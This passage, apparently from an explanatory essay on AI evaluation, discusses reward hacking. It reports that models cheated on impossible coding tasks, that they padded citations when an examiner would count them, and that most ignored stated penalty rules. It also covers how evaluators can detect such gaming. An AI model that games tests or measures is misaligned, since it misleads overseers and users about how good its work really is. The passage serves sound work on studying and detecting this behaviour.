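Their coding experiments come closer to a direct comparison of instructions. Adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt cut cheating on the impossible tasks from 27% to 2%. Most of that improvement disappeared when the team added that the model's only goal was to make the tests pass. The added sentence also told the model to disregard any rule that stood in the way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stating the goal from the effect of cancelling the principles.

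A model that adds references after reading that an examiner will count them may only be following instructions, as with Naboulsi's request for citations. Whether or not it is, the measure has gone up without a matching rise in support. It is also useful to compare the results with those under a rule that requires supporting citations. If that rule raises the number of supporting citations, the model was able to find better evidence but had no reason to do so under the simple count.

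A model that behaves the same with and without the rule may still be gaming the measure. If it cites heavily on every question, it may not change when a prompt mentions citations. Models can also ignore a stated rule, as most did on medical questions when Mohamadi and colleagues warned them about penalties. The evaluator therefore has to look at both the level of support in each version and the difference between versions. Comparing the model with a copy saved before post-training would help reveal a habit that no longer depends on the prompt.
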